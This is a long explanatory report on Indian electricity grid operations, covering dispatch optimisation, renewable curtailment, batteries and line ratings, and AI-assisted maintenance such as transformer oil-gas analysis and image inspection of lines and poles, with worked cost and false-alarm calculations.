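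Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW. A distant plant could supply all of it at ₹2.50 a kilowatt-hour, but the line to the city carries only 700 MW, so a local plant supplies the other 300 MW at ₹5. The city's power then costs ₹32.5 lakh an hour instead of ₹25 lakh. One more megawatt of line capacity would save ₹2,500 an hour. Optimisation software calculates this saving, called a shadow price, for every limit, so planners can see which lines are worth upgrading.

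Dispatch is "security-constrained" if the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or plant. Where two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW, operators may have to limit the pair to 1,000 MW in total, because either line would take the whole flow if the other failed. Each line then carries only half its capacity, but the pair cannot safely carry more. Software that detects congestion therefore has to calculate the flows after each possible failure as well as the present ones.

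If a forecast error or a breakdown uses up the reserves, the control room orders plants to raise or lower their output directly.

### The software India already uses

Since April 2024, Grid India's national centre has run an automatic unit-commitment calculation at 3 pm each day. It lists the coal and other thermal units that must stay on at minimum output so that enough reserve is available the following evening. *Implementation and operation of Security Constrained Unit Commitment in Indian power system* (Chilukuri, Rehman, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), written by Grid India staff, credits the calculation with keeping plants available for the evening peak. The paper also describes its limits. All the thermal plants are often already at or near minimum output, so operators cannot lower their output further when there is too much power, and the frequency rises.

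Since April 2019, Grid India has run security-constrained economic dispatch for plants that sell power between states, according to *Optimising Power Despatch* (Soonee and De, 2025). The software starts from the schedules that plants and buyers have agreed and shifts output from expensive plants to cheaper ones. It saved more than ₹50 billion in six years, according to *SECED* (Power Line, 2025). The software ignores emissions, so cheap, highly polluting coal plants run more often than cleaner but more expensive ones. A version that includes emissions is in development.

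Plants, storage and power lines are usually scheduled with linear programming, a method that dates from the 1940s and is not AI. It calculates the lowest-cost schedule from the costs and limits that engineers enter, and can prove that no cheaper schedule meets the same limits. The quality of the schedule depends on the accuracy of the plant data and the demand forecast, and machine learning can improve the forecast.

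Soonee, Chattopadhyay and De (2024) point out in *Optimising Dispatch* that few states use economic dispatch properly within their borders, although buying power makes up 70 to 80 per cent of a typical discom's spending. In a pilot in Maharashtra, the State Load Despatch Centre and IIT Bombay calculated optimised schedules for 51 generators alongside the existing merit-order schedules, but never used them to control the grid (*Intra-State Security Constrained Economic Despatch Online Pilot in Maharashtra*, 2026). To get comparable results, the team ran the latest version of its software on all the data from July to December 2025.

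| Method | Saving over six months | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise each discom's plants separately | ₹6.09 crore | 0.04 per cent |
| Optimise all plants together | ₹44.74 crore | 0.28 per cent |

The existing method sometimes scheduled plants to change output faster than they could. The new schedules stayed within the plants' limits, and the software solved each one in only 10 to 20 seconds. *Optimizing intra-state generation dispatch for economic efficiency* (2026), a study of the previous year's data, also found consistent savings.

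Most of the saving came from letting discoms share plants. When discoms schedule separately, one may run an expensive plant while another has a cheap one to spare. Changing that takes an agreement between the discoms and their regulator. If full optimisation saves 0.28 per cent, a supplier who promises 5 per cent from smarter dispatch should explain where the rest would come from.

### Faster power-flow calculations and advice on switching

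Electricity spreads over every available path between plant and customer, regardless of contracts. Engineers use power-flow calculations to find the resulting flows and voltages. Each calculation is quick, but a control room may need many. Checking 1,000 possible failures under 100 versions of tomorrow's weather takes 100,000 calculations. At a tenth of a second each, they would take one processor nearly three hours. A neural network trained on solved cases might take a millisecond each, or under two minutes in total.

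Google DeepMind published a test of such a network, CANOS, in 2024. On simulated grids with up to 10,000 connection points, it produced schedules that cost within 1 per cent of those from a conventional solver, in as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds. A 1 per cent error would be more than three times Maharashtra's entire saving from optimisation. Maharashtra's conventional software already finishes with most of the 15-minute block to spare, so extra speed is more useful for studying failures and weather scenarios than for routine scheduling.

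A network's answers can also break the limits, because it predicts a solution instead of solving the equations. Engineers can deal with this by having the network pick out the 50 most dangerous failures and then checking those with a conventional calculation. A buyer should ask how many real overloads the network missed and how large they were, because a network with a low average error can still miss an overload that causes a blackout.

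Learning methods can also help operators decide which switches to open or close. Opening a line or rearranging connections at a substation changes the path power takes, which can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. But 20 switches have more than a million possible combinations, and some would make matters worse. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones keep the grid running.

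RTE, France's transmission operator, has tested this approach in public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. One contest in 2020 used a simulated grid of 36 substations. The winning software did much better than a controller that did nothing, but it did not keep the grid running in every scenario. Like the CANOS test, the contest did not involve a real grid. An Indian control room could start with software that suggests a switching action, which the operator then checks with an ordinary power-flow calculation.

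### Planning when batteries charge

A battery's owner earns money by charging it when power is cheap and discharging it when power is expensive. On 21 May 2026, exchange prices were ₹1.56 a unit for 1 pm and ₹10 for 6:30 pm. At those prices, an owner who bought 100 MWh and lost 15 per cent in storage would have paid ₹1.56 lakh and sold the rest for ₹8.5 lakh. When prices follow the same pattern every day, a simple timer can capture most of this profit, so a company selling AI for batteries should compare the AI's results with a timer's.

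Timing is harder for a battery that also has to reduce curtailment. Suppose the line out of a solar cluster reaches capacity at 11 am. If the battery starts charging at 8 am, it takes power that the line could have carried, and may be full before the surplus begins. With a good forecast of solar output and line flows, the operator can leave the battery empty until 11. Machine learning can supply the forecast, and ordinary optimisation can turn it into a charging plan. Reinforcement learning could choose the charging times directly, but engineers would find it harder to check why it chose them.

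### Line limits that follow the weather

Current heats a wire, and a hot wire expands and sags towards the ground. Operators often use a fixed limit that assumes hot air and little wind. A dynamic line rating uses actual or forecast weather instead. If the air temperature is the only thing that changes, the safe current is roughly proportional to

√(highest safe wire temperature − air temperature)

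A wire that can safely reach 75°C can carry about 22 per cent more current when the air is at 30°C than at 45°C. Wind can raise this limit much further. Machine learning can predict the wind along each stretch of line from weather forecasts and past sensor readings. Operators should use the low end of the predicted range, because the stretch with the least wind sets the limit for the whole line.

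The method would probably help less in Rajasthan on a still May afternoon, when the air may already be as hot as the fixed limit assumes. It cannot help where a transformer or unstable voltage sets the limit. It is still worth testing on lines where overheating is the first limit reached. Grid India and the Central Transmission Utility, which plans the interstate network, agreed at a meeting in December 2025 to examine the method for Rajasthan, according to Business Standard's *Rajasthan renewable energy curtailment persists, over 4 GW capacity at risk*.

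### How much solar and wind power India curtails

India curtailed 8,133 GWh of solar power from April to June 2026, Naik told parliament. The monthly figures were 2,417 GWh in April, 3,235 in May and 2,481 in June, according to Business Standard's *Solar power curtailment of 8133 GWh in April-June this year* (2026). The total equalled 14 per cent of solar output, according to Business Standard's *India weighs low-cost loans for RE projects hit by power curbs* (2026).

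Other counts are much lower. The Indian Express' *Why India curtailed solar energy during peak summer power demand* used Grid India data and found 694 GWh for April, less than a third of the official figure. pv magazine's *India's grid capacity puzzle* (2026) gives 6,825 GWh for all renewables in the first half of the year, including 4,729 GWh of solar.

The official figure probably includes lost output from plants that never received permission to send their full output, while the other figures mainly count cuts to output that operators had already scheduled. About 12 GW of plants face such restrictions around midday. If they lost four hours of output a day, the total over three months would be roughly 4,400 GWh, enough to explain much of the gap. Showing that AI has reduced curtailment requires using the same counting method before and after its introduction.

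| Period | Energy curtailed | What the figure covers | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to December 2025 | 2,300 GWh | Solar, under emergency orders | Independent |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 6,900 GWh | Solar and wind, because lines were late | Official |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,100 GWh | Renewables, to keep coal plants at minimum output | Independent |
| January to March 2026 | 300 GWh | Renewables, because of transmission limits | Independent |
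| January to June 2026 | 6,825 GWh | Renewables, all causes | Independent |
| April to June 2026 | 8,133 GWh | Solar, all causes | Official |

**Late transmission lines** seem to be the largest cause. The 6,900 GWh figure comes from another of Naik's replies to parliament, which Daily Excelsior's *Around 6900 GWh power restricted from evacuation in FY26* (2026) reports. Developers can build a solar plant faster than a transmission company can build the line to it. Until the line is ready, the plant may get only temporary access to the network, using whatever capacity plants with permanent access leave unused. About 21 GW had temporary access in July 2026. Plants with temporary access lost nearly 39 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Crisil figures in Construction World's *Over 35 GW Renewable Capacity May Face Grid Curtailment in FY27* (2026). Rajasthan and Gujarat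 were worst affected, with 13 to 14 GW of plants facing cuts of up to 50 per cent.

In Rajasthan, more than 4 GW of plants had to shut down almost completely between 11 am and 2 pm in December 2025. Curtailment got worse after a new high-voltage line from Khetri to Narela opened on 12 December. A developers' association, citing Grid India data, said the line had added only about 600 MW of usable capacity. When the line opened, about 4.8 GW of plants gained permanent access to the grid, which may have left less room for plants with temporary access.

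*Transmission gaps are beginning to constrain India's rapid renewables integration* (2026), by the think tank Ember, attributes 300 GWh of curtailment in early 2026 to transmission limits, nearly two-thirds of the total for those months. India lost 34 GWh to curtailment on 30 March alone, according to pv magazine's *PV curtailment on the rise in India* (2026).

**Inflexible coal plants** force operators to curtail renewable power even where lines have spare capacity. On 6 March 2026, coal output fell by about 49 GW in six hours as the sun rose, then climbed by 51 GW in three hours towards evening, according to TaiyangNews' *India Needs 10 GWh Battery Storage To Cut RE Curtailment* (2026). Operators kept the plants on at midday because they would need them after dark. Ember estimates that coal inflexibility led to the curtailment of 2,100 GWh of renewable power in 2025-26, or 1.3 per cent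 of renewable generation, as reported in ESS News' *India needs 10 GWh of batteries to avoid renewable curtailment* (2026).

Curtailment is much higher on the worst days than on average. It peaked at 23 GW between May and November 2025, according to Construction World's *Renewable Curtailment Reaches 23 GW Amid Coal Flexibility Limits*. On 25 May, operators reduced the national thermal fleet to about 58 per cent of capacity and cut nearly 10 GW of solar, but the grid frequency still rose to 50.48 Hz. Some plants within states could not reduce their output to 55 per cent.

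Solar plants receive compensation for these emergency cuts. pv magazine's *India curtailed 2.3 TWh of solar between May and December 2025* (2026) puts the payments at ₹5.75 billion to ₹6.9 billion, or ₹2.50 to ₹3 a kilowatt-hour. Plants whose output is limited by a missing transmission line are not guaranteed compensation. Industry sources told Reuters that limited transmission had cost renewable developers about ₹45 billion since February 2025, and that the government was considering low-interest loans for them.

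**System security** is harder to measure because it overlaps with the other two causes. Renewable clusters had 68 major disturbances between January 2022 and June 2025, with losses of up to 7 GW (Das, *India sees 68 major renewable sector grid disturbances*). In most, plants had failed to meet the rules for staying connected when the voltage briefly dips or rises. Operators may limit a cluster's output so that the rest of the grid can survive its sudden loss. In Rajasthan, Grid India blamed voltage oscillations and weak connection points as well as heavily loaded lines.

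### Can AI reduce curtailment?

Joshi said in February 2026 that "we have to arrive at an AI-based technology solution" to curtailment and that work had started (Keshari, *Govt to push AI solutions to improve grid stability, RE integration*). Press coverage of his February and October remarks reports no measured reduction in curtailment, so the best test for now is to work out what software could do about each cause.

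Suppose a district's solar plants can produce 10 GW at noon. Local customers use 2 GW, and the line to the rest of the country can carry 6 GW.

| Step | Solar power unused |
|---|---|
| Present situation | 10 − 2 − 6 = 2 GW |
| Perfect forecast | 2 GW |
| Line limit raised by 10 per cent, to 6.6 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Batteries added that can charge at 1.4 GW | None |

With a perfect forecast, operators would know exactly how much power they will waste, but the line would still carry only 6 GW. Raising its limit with a dynamic rating recovers 0.6 GW. If the surplus lasts three hours, storing the remaining 1.4 GW would mean buying batteries with room for 4.2 GWh. Software can plan when they charge. After losses, they could send about 3.6 GWh down the same line in the evening, when it has space.

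Forecasts would help if operators had been leaving a safety margin. Operators unsure of the output might hold back 2.5 GW instead of 2 GW, and a better forecast could recover the extra 0.5 GW.

The gain could be larger where coal is the cause. If operators expect a hot evening and keep 10 GW more coal capacity running than they turn out to need, those plants produce at least 5.5 GW at noon. A better evening forecast would let operators shut some of them and take more solar power. Forecast errors were one cause of the emergency cuts in 2025, according to pv magazine. But on 25 May the thermal fleet was already close to its minimum, and by midday software could have done little except share out the cuts.

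Software can help with the security problem by detecting oscillations earlier and suggesting safer limits. But developers still have to correct inverter settings, and some sites need equipment that steadies the voltage.

Joshi's claim is therefore right in principle, but AI can probably remove only a small part of the present curtailment. The developer Serentica, for example, forecasts its output with machine learning and, according to Business Standard, also uses autonomous scheduling. Yet its chief executive told The Indian Express that some of its projects were losing up to 70 per cent to curtailment, mainly because they had only temporary access to the network.

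### New lines, batteries and reservoirs

The government's main response is to build more transmission lines and battery storage. On 30 September 2026 the Cabinet approved Green Energy Corridor Phase III, a ₹1.86 trillion programme due for completion by 2032-33. *Cabinet clears ₹1.86 trn green energy corridor scheme with battery storage* (Singh, 2026) reports that about ₹1.36 trillion is for transmission lines within states, to carry 135 GW of renewable power, and ₹500 billion is for 50 GWh of batteries. The Union government will contribute ₹541 billion. The Tribune's *Cabinet clears Rs 1.86 lakh crore Green Energy Corridor-III* (2026) reports that officials at the Cabinet briefing said lines had to come before new renewable plants.

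The lines will cost about ₹1 crore for each megawatt they enable. At that price, the 0.6 GW that a dynamic rating adds in the example would be worth roughly ₹600 crore if it were available whenever the line was full. Sensors and software would almost certainly cost far less, so they are worth trying while construction continues.

Phase III will not directly fix the interstate lines that most plants with temporary access depend on. India has met only about 80 per cent of its annual transmission targets over the past five years, according to Ember's *India lost 300 million units of renewable energy owing to transmission constraints* (2026), and one in four major schemes is at least a year late. Das (2026) also asks in *GEC III* whether lines and storage can keep pace with new plants, since the country added 20.87 GW of renewable capacity between April and August 2026.

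Batteries are quicker to install. Ember estimates that 3 to 4 GW of two-hour batteries at the substations where solar power enters the grid could have absorbed most of the energy lost to transmission limits in early 2026. Solar power stored this way would cost ₹7 to ₹8 a kilowatt-hour, less than the ₹10 that many states pay at peak times. Ember also estimates that the coal problem required about 10 GWh of storage in 2025-26. Phase III's 50 GWh looks ample by comparison, but surplus solar power will grow as developers build more plants. In November, Joshi said the Cabinet had also approved a ₹14,500 crore solar storage scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *Solar storage plan to address peak-hour demand problem, says Pralhad Joshi* (2026).

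Storage would also make better use of the lines. Garg, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Green power transmission development in India* that transmission corridors have spare capacity once solar output falls. A battery beside the solar plants can use that capacity to deliver power after sunset.

Pumped storage plants pump water uphill with surplus power and later release it through turbines. They can run for 6 to 10 hours, longer than most batteries. India has about 7 GW in operation and 16 GW under construction, and the CEA wants 100 GW by 2035-36, at a cost of ₹5 trillion to ₹6 trillion, Prasad said in Business Standard. Another 9 GW has reached detailed planning. To meet the target, developers would have to complete all the projects under construction and in detailed planning, plus about 68 GW of the 75 GW at the survey stage.

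The CEA has proposed a phased plan to lower the minimum output of coal plants from 55 to 40 per cent of capacity by 2030. If the country needs 150 GW of coal power in the evening, the plants must produce at least 82.5 GW at noon under the 55 per cent minimum. At 40 per cent, they could produce 60 GW, leaving room for another 22.5 GW of solar.

Eliminating all curtailment would cost too much. Hindustan Times' *Power from renewables should not be curtailed* (2026) acknowledges that curtailment can be economical during short surpluses. If a megawatt of extra line capacity were useful for only 100 hours a year, it would save 100 MWh of solar power, worth ₹2.5 lakh at ₹2.50 a kilowatt-hour. If the line costs ₹1 crore a megawatt, interest at 8 per cent would be ₹8 lakh a year.

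## Finding equipment that is about to fail

Khattar told the October conclave that India has to "move beyond a reactive system", according to Hindustan Times. For maintenance crews, this would mean predictive maintenance, which engineers have tried to do for decades with oil samples and patrols. Machine learning can help them interpret the results, but it can't predict failures that have no warning signs.

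### When to repair

| Approach | When it is the right choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After failure | The part is cheap, quick to replace and harmless when it fails | A lamp in a control cabinet |
| By calendar | Wear or dirt builds up at a steady rate | Cleaning a transformer's bushings, the insulators that carry its terminals through the tank, once a year |
| By condition | Failure is expensive and gives a measurable warning | Acting when the gases in a large transformer's oil increase |

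Maintenance on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and audit, but crews spend much of their time on healthy equipment, and opening a transformer can let in moisture. Condition-based maintenance avoids some of that work, although crews still have to test on a schedule. Under guidelines in the Central Electricity Authority's *Minutes of the meeting of the Standing Committee of the Experts* (2025), transmission companies should test the gases in transformer oil every six months. If a fault takes three months to grow from its first measurable sign to a breakdown, testing every six months will catch about half of such faults. Monthly testing would catch nearly all, and a permanent sensor would leave more time to act.

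Official accounts of how far India has moved to condition-based maintenance differ. In December 2023 a member of parliament asked how many substations used AI for predictive maintenance. The Ministry of Power's *Modern and Smart Power Transmission System* (2023) gave no number, but stated that all grid substations used sensors for predictive maintenance. Two years later the CEA's experts found that many utilities still serviced equipment mainly on a fixed schedule and that most state utilities lacked adequate modern diagnostic tools. The experts' account is more convincing because they had been investigating actual failures.

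### Gases in a transformer's oil

A large transformer has copper windings wrapped in paper and immersed in oil, which insulates and cools them. Heat and electrical discharges break down the oil and paper into gases that dissolve in the oil. In dissolved-gas analysis, a laboratory measures these gases in parts per million (ppm).

| Gas | What it usually indicates |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Weak electrical discharges, though most other faults also produce some |
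| Methane and ethane | Moderately overheated oil |
| Ethylene | Very hot oil |
| Acetylene | Arcing |
| Carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide | Overheated or ageing paper |

Engineers diagnose the fault from the proportions of the gases. The Duval triangle, a widely used chart, uses the relative amounts of methane, ethylene and acetylene to identify faults such as arcing or oil hotter than 700°C. The international standard IEC 60599 uses ratios between pairs of gases. Under one of its rules, a ratio of carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide below 3, together with hydrogen and other fault gases, probably means the fault involves the paper.

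A transformer at Koderma in Jharkhand shows how hard these rules can be to apply. It belonged to the Damodar Valley Corporation (DVC), a state-owned power company, and burned beyond repair on 2 June 2025. The ratios below are calculated from the transformer's gas history, which the Central Electricity Authority published.

| Oil sample | Hydrogen (ppm) | Ethylene (ppm) | Carbon monoxide (ppm) | Carbon dioxide ÷ carbon monoxide |
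|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 26 | 66 | 568 | 3.5 |
| September 2019 | 195 | 81 | 546 | 3.1 |
| November 2021, after filtering | 0 | 9 | 44 | 11.0 |
| June 2022 | 10 | 26 | 97 | 10.1 |
| September 2023 | 33 | 67 | 197 | 6.4 |
| October 2024 | 134 | 86 | 370 | 6.2 |
| December 2024 | 116 | 85 | 408 | 4.7 |
| April 2025, after filtering | Not detectable | 17 | 82 | 15.6 |
| May 2025 | Not detectable | 18 | 77 | 16.6 |

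The CEA's committee concluded that the ratio was below or approaching 3 in 2018, 2019 and December 2024. In DVC's figures it was never below 3, so software that applied the rule literally would have raised no alarm. The Duval triangle puts the December 2024 sample in the zone for oil above 700°C. But the standard's main test for overheating requires more methane than hydrogen, and this sample had less than half as much methane as hydrogen.

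The trend was clearer than any single reading. Between June 2022 and October 2024, hydrogen rose from 10 to 134 ppm and carbon monoxide nearly quadrupled. The committee therefore advises utilities to watch trends.

In January 2025 DVC filtered the oil, although its water content and electrical strength were acceptable. Filtering removes the gases without repairing whatever produces them. The next two samples looked normal, but the transformer failed four months after the filtering. Software that analyses these results therefore needs the filtering dates, or it will classify a faulty transformer as healthy because its oil is clean.

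The Koderma record may look like a clearer warning now than it did before the fire. The gases hardly changed between April and May 2025, so something new may have caused the failure. The manufacturer had not finished its analysis when the committee met. Hydrogen had been higher in 2019, nearly six years before the fire, and if DVC had replaced the transformer then, it would have lost years of useful service.

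### Temperature and load

Heat shortens the life of the paper, and the heat produced in the windings rises with the square of the current. At 120 per cent of its rated load, a transformer's windings produce 44 per cent more heat than at full load. For ordinary insulating paper, engineers estimate the rate of ageing as

relative ageing = 2^((T − 98) / 6)

where T is the temperature in °C at the hottest point of the winding. At 110°C the paper ages four times as fast as at 98°C, so six hours at that temperature use up a normal day's life. A utility might accept that on a few very hot evenings but not all summer.

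Monitoring a transformer's temperature is a good use for machine learning because the software doesn't need examples of failure. Engineers train it on the transformer's load, the air temperature and the oil temperature while the transformer is healthy. If it later predicts oil at 70°C and the sensor shows 78°C, a fan may have stopped or dirt may be blocking the radiators, and a crew can check both in an hour.

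### What a trained model adds

A model can combine a transformer's gas trends, temperature, load, age and repair history into one estimate of its risk of failure, such as a 5 per cent chance this year. Engineers can use these estimates to decide which of several hundred transformers to examine first. *Refining Open-Source Asset Management Tools* (Rajora, Sanz Bobi and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI for this purpose because fixed schedules make it hard to set priorities when conditions change and data are incomplete.

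India has few recorded failures from which such a model could learn. Utilities reported 17 failures of transformers of 220 kilovolts (kV) and above in the first half of 2025 and 11 in the second half, according to Power Line's *Transformer Failure* (2026). A summary by Legality Simplified lists 36 for the previous 18 months. The CEA's committee believes that many failures go unreported, and it received 14 of the 17 detailed reports only after writing to the utilities. POWERGRID has thousands of transformers but does not appear among the reporting utilities in either half of 2025.

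Age is less useful for predicting failure than one might expect. Of the 28 transformers that failed in 2025, eight had been in service for less than five years and only seven for more than 20. But these figures can understate age, because the CEA restarts the count when a utility returns a repaired transformer to service. One at Chandrapur in Maharashtra, built in 1975, returned from repair on 3 January 2025 and failed 11 days later. Software that used its recorded years of service would treat it as new.

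Many failures also start outside the transformer. At least seven of the 17 in early 2025 followed lightning or a short circuit on nearby equipment. Gas tests can't predict a lightning strike, though they may identify a weakened transformer that is less likely to survive one. They can also miss faults that develop quickly. At Jaunpur in Uttar Pradesh, a transformer passed its gas test in October 2024 and failed the following March while carrying about a quarter of its rated load.

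When a model flags a transformer, engineers should start with the cheapest check, a repeat oil sample within days. If gas levels in the oil are still rising, they can reduce the load while they arrange an outage. Cutting the load to 70 per cent roughly halves the heat in the windings. They can then test the windings and bushings, look inside the tank if necessary, and decide whether to repair or replace the transformer.

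An early warning is valuable partly because replacements take a long time to arrive. DVC obtained a transformer from POWERGRID after the Koderma fire, but workers were still installing it three months later. The failed transformer's ordinary gas alarm had gone off 95 seconds before the protection system disconnected it.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose 10 of a utility's 1,000 large transformers fail in a year, and a model catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. That gives 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. If failures were more common, a much larger share of the same model's alarms would be correct.

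| Failures a year per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7 per cent |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14 per cent |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64 per cent |

One right alarm in seven can still be a bargain. An alarm is worth checking if

cost of the check < chance that the alarm is right × saving from an early repair

Suppose checking an alarm costs ₹2 lakh, and an early repair saves ₹5 crore compared with a fire and an emergency replacement. Checking all 58 alarms would cost ₹1.16 crore, and repairs prompted by the eight correct ones would save up to ₹40 crore. Checking would therefore be worthwhile at up to about ₹69 lakh per alarm. If the utility instead replaced every flagged transformer without checking, at ₹10 crore each, it would spend about ₹500 crore replacing healthy ones.

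The ₹40 crore overstates what the model saves if the utility already tests its oil. If those tests catch six of the ten failures and the model catches the same six plus two more, the model saves ₹10 crore. After paying for the checks, the utility has about ₹8.8 crore a year left for software and sensors, or ₹88,000 per transformer, and the project loses money if they cost more.

A further test on the flagged transformers removes most of the false alarms. If an oil sample confirms 90 per cent of the failing transformers and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the healthy ones, about 7 correct alarms and 5 false ones remain. That is few enough for engineers to take all 12 out of service for a closer look. The calculation is valid only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the model already uses the gas readings, the second test will remove fewer errors.

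Buyers should also ask what period a false-alarm rate covers. A model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy transformers every month would produce nearly 600 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 75 would be right, so crews would soon stop checking them. Grid India's head, Samir Chandra Saxena, named false positives among the risks of using AI on the grid, according to Down To Earth's *India to deploy AI for real-time grid risk detection, cyber security*.

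### Photographs of lines and towers

Lines and towers have few sensors, so crews inspect them by eye. Pandya (2026), who heads engineering at IndiGrid, reports in *AI for Asset Maintenance* that ground patrols take 50 to 60 per cent of the industry's maintenance effort and infrared scanning another 15 to 20 per cent, leaving about 20 per cent for repairs and other productive work. IndiGrid has nearly 9,700 circuit kilometres of transmission lines. It expects drones and software to free nearly 30 per cent of technicians' time. If the technicians spent all of that time on repairs, they could do more than twice as many.

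IndiGrid's software learned from more than 100,000 photographs, in which people had marked over a million components and defects. It looks for 16 types of defect in new photographs. Development took about a year and three rounds of adjustment. The software can find loose bolts and badly fitted grading rings. Grading rings spread the voltage evenly along an insulator and are hard to check from the ground.

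Drone inspections of three IndiGrid networks identified about 31,000 defects. Pandya does not report how many were urgent or how many a crew confirmed. A list that long is useful only if someone ranks it, because a loose bolt can trip a high-voltage line while a little surface rust can wait. Repair crews should record whether each defect was real so that engineers can correct the software. Someone should also check a random sample of photographs in which the software found nothing, to estimate how many defects it misses.

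Pandya puts the software's accuracy at around 75 per cent, but accuracy can mean several things. If two photographs in 100 show a broken insulator, a program that never reports one is 98 per cent accurate. A maintenance manager needs to know what share of real defects the software finds and what share of the defects it reports are real.

Some defects don't show in an ordinary photograph. POWERGRID had 79 line outages from insulator failures in 2025, 82 per cent of them in the rainy season, according to Power Peak Digest's *Insulator failures strain India’s transmission grid*. In polymer insulators, current can travel unseen between the core and the rubber housing. Many of the failed units had been able to pass the standard tests in force when they were made. A CEA committee recommended inspecting polymer insulators on the highest-voltage lines before each monsoon with thermal cameras and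 with drones that detect ultraviolet light from electrical discharges. It also wants manufacturers to thicken the rubber from 3 to 5 mm, which would prevent some failures.

Photographs are also of limited use against storms. According to T&D India, utilities reported 75 tower failures in the first half of 2025, almost as many as in all of 2024, and blamed most on high winds or heavy rain. An inspection can find the rust or missing bolts that weaken a tower, but it can't prevent a sound tower from failing in wind stronger than it was designed to withstand.

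### PG-AMRIT and POWERGRID's reliability

POWERGRID has used its own image-inspection system, PG-AMRIT, since January 2024. Power Line's *POWERGRID* (2025), based on a company presentation, describes how it works. A worker photographs a tower with a phone app, which accepts pictures only if they are taken within a set distance of the site. The app sends them to a central server, where a neural network checks them for more than 47 types of defect, including damaged insulators, corrosion, missing bolts and birds' nests. The company is adding drone pictures to find defects that are not visible from the ground.

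PG-AMRIT processes about 100 photographs a minute. At ten photographs a tower, it could cover POWERGRID's nearly 300,000 towers in three weeks. Getting workers to the towers takes far longer, so the system mainly saves the time they would spend writing up defects.

POWERGRID reports an accuracy of over 80 per cent for the major types of defect, but it has not said how it defines accuracy or published the number of towers covered. The company's PALMS program combines test and operating data to assess the condition of equipment, including more than 9,200 circuit breakers. Another program uses satellite images to forecast where trees will grow too close to a line, and POWERGRID has tried it on six lines.

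The best evidence of a benefit is that POWERGRID's lines now trip less often. The average fell from 0.33 trips per line in 2021-22 to 0.26 in 2025-26, according to PSU Watch's *Power Grid FY26*, which partly credits AI-based defect detection, along with drone patrols and continuous monitoring of transformers. PG-AMRIT was not running for the first half of that period. Nobody has published a comparison of lines with and without it, though POWERGRID could make one from its own records.

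POWERGRID has little room to improve its system's availability. Hindustan Times' *POWERGRID holds 37th annual general meeting* puts average availability above 99.81 per cent, and POWERGRID's *Transcript of 37th Annual General Meeting* (2026) gives 99.84 per cent for 2025-26. At 99.81 per cent, the average line or transformer is out of service for less than 17 hours a year, some of it probably for planned work. Preventing every outage would add less than 0.2 percentage points. AI could still pay for itself by reducing the cost of patrols or preventing the loss of one critical transformer, though neither would change the average much.

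### Leaning poles in Andhra Pradesh

APEPDCL, the eastern discom in Andhra Pradesh, uses phone cameras and AI software to find leaning poles and tilted cross-arms, the horizontal bars that hold the wires. A leaning pole may fall in the next storm or let its wires sag within reach of people below. The discom installed the software on a server in its data centre in March 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *APEPDCL Rolls Out AI-Powered Grid System To Predict And Prevent Outages*. The discom's engineers built it with students from Andhra University and a Bengaluru technology company, and linemen took the training pictures.

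Using phones instead of drones kept costs down and let linemen take pictures on their usual rounds. The discom planned to add checks for insulator defects and vegetation, and by June 2026 the system was checking insulators, according to Power Line's *Rise of AI* (2026).

Deccan Chronicle calls the detection accurate but gives no error rate, number of poles inspected or number of outages prevented. A pole that leans directly towards the camera looks upright, but a second photograph taken at right angles to the first would show the lean. APEPDCL could measure the system's accuracy cheaply by having a crew check 200 randomly chosen poles with a plumb line, including poles that the software classified as straight.

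### Small transformers

Distribution transformers, which serve a street or village, fail far more often than large ones. About 10 per cent of India's fail each year, or nearly 1.3 million, according to Legality Simplified's *CEA mandates uniform design and maintenance to curb high distribution transformer failure*, a summary of a CEA meeting in October 2025. Rediff Money's *Transformer Failures in India* (2025) reports a rate of 1.9 per cent in Kerala and above 20 per cent in some northern states. The rate is 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at CESC, the private discom in Kolkata, and below 0.5 per cent at Tata Power-DDL in Delhi. If the whole country matched Kerala's rate, it would have over a million fewer failures a year.

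The meeting identified mostly ordinary causes, including overload, unbalanced load, poor earthing, badly chosen fuses, poor repairs and oil theft. The manufacturers' association said moisture was involved in nearly 90 per cent of failures. It has an interest in how buyers specify transformers, but leaking seals and poor repairs would both let moisture in.

Most of these problems have remedies that don't need AI. Tata Power-DDL investigates the cause of every failure, uses better seals, and tin-plates winding connections to prevent oxidation. Participants at the CEA's meeting agreed to adopt modern seals and tin-plated joints more widely. Power Peak Digest reports that an association of discoms followed in May 2026 with a standard specification for buying distribution transformers.

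Discoms can find overloads with meters and arithmetic. Suppose the three phases of a 100 kVA transformer, each rated at about 33 kVA, carry 45, 20 and 10 kVA. The first phase is 35 per cent over its limit and its winding produces about 80 per cent more heat than at its rated load, even though the total of 75 kVA is within the transformer's rating. A meter on the transformer shows this at once, and a crew can correct it by moving some homes to another phase. If all three phases are overloaded, the discom needs a larger transformer or a second one, because replacing a burnt-out transformer with another of the same size will lead to the same failure.

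Prediction by itself wouldn't reduce the number of transformers that wear out. If software predicts that a leaking transformer will fail next month, the discom can replace it before customers lose supply, but it still has to buy or repair a transformer. A better seal might have kept the old one running for years.

Machine learning is most useful when a discom has more problem transformers than it can visit and must decide where to send crews. In the earlier example, nearly two in three alarms would be right if 10 per cent of transformers failed, but only about one in 13 would be right if the failure rate were 0.5 per cent. The discoms with the most to gain may also have faulty asset records, which would make the software's predictions worse.

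CESC gives more than 9,200 transformers a health score and monitors them remotely through smart meters. It also refurbishes faulty transformers thoroughly and is replacing a type of tap changer, the switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage. The meeting summary does not separate the effects of these measures.

A discom with a high failure rate should probably start with seals, fuses, repair quality and a monthly list of overloaded transformers. It could then test whether machine learning adds anything. Crews would choose which transformers to visit from the overload list in half its districts and with a trained model in the other half. If crews using the model don't find more failing transformers per visit, the list is good enough.

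## Predicting outages

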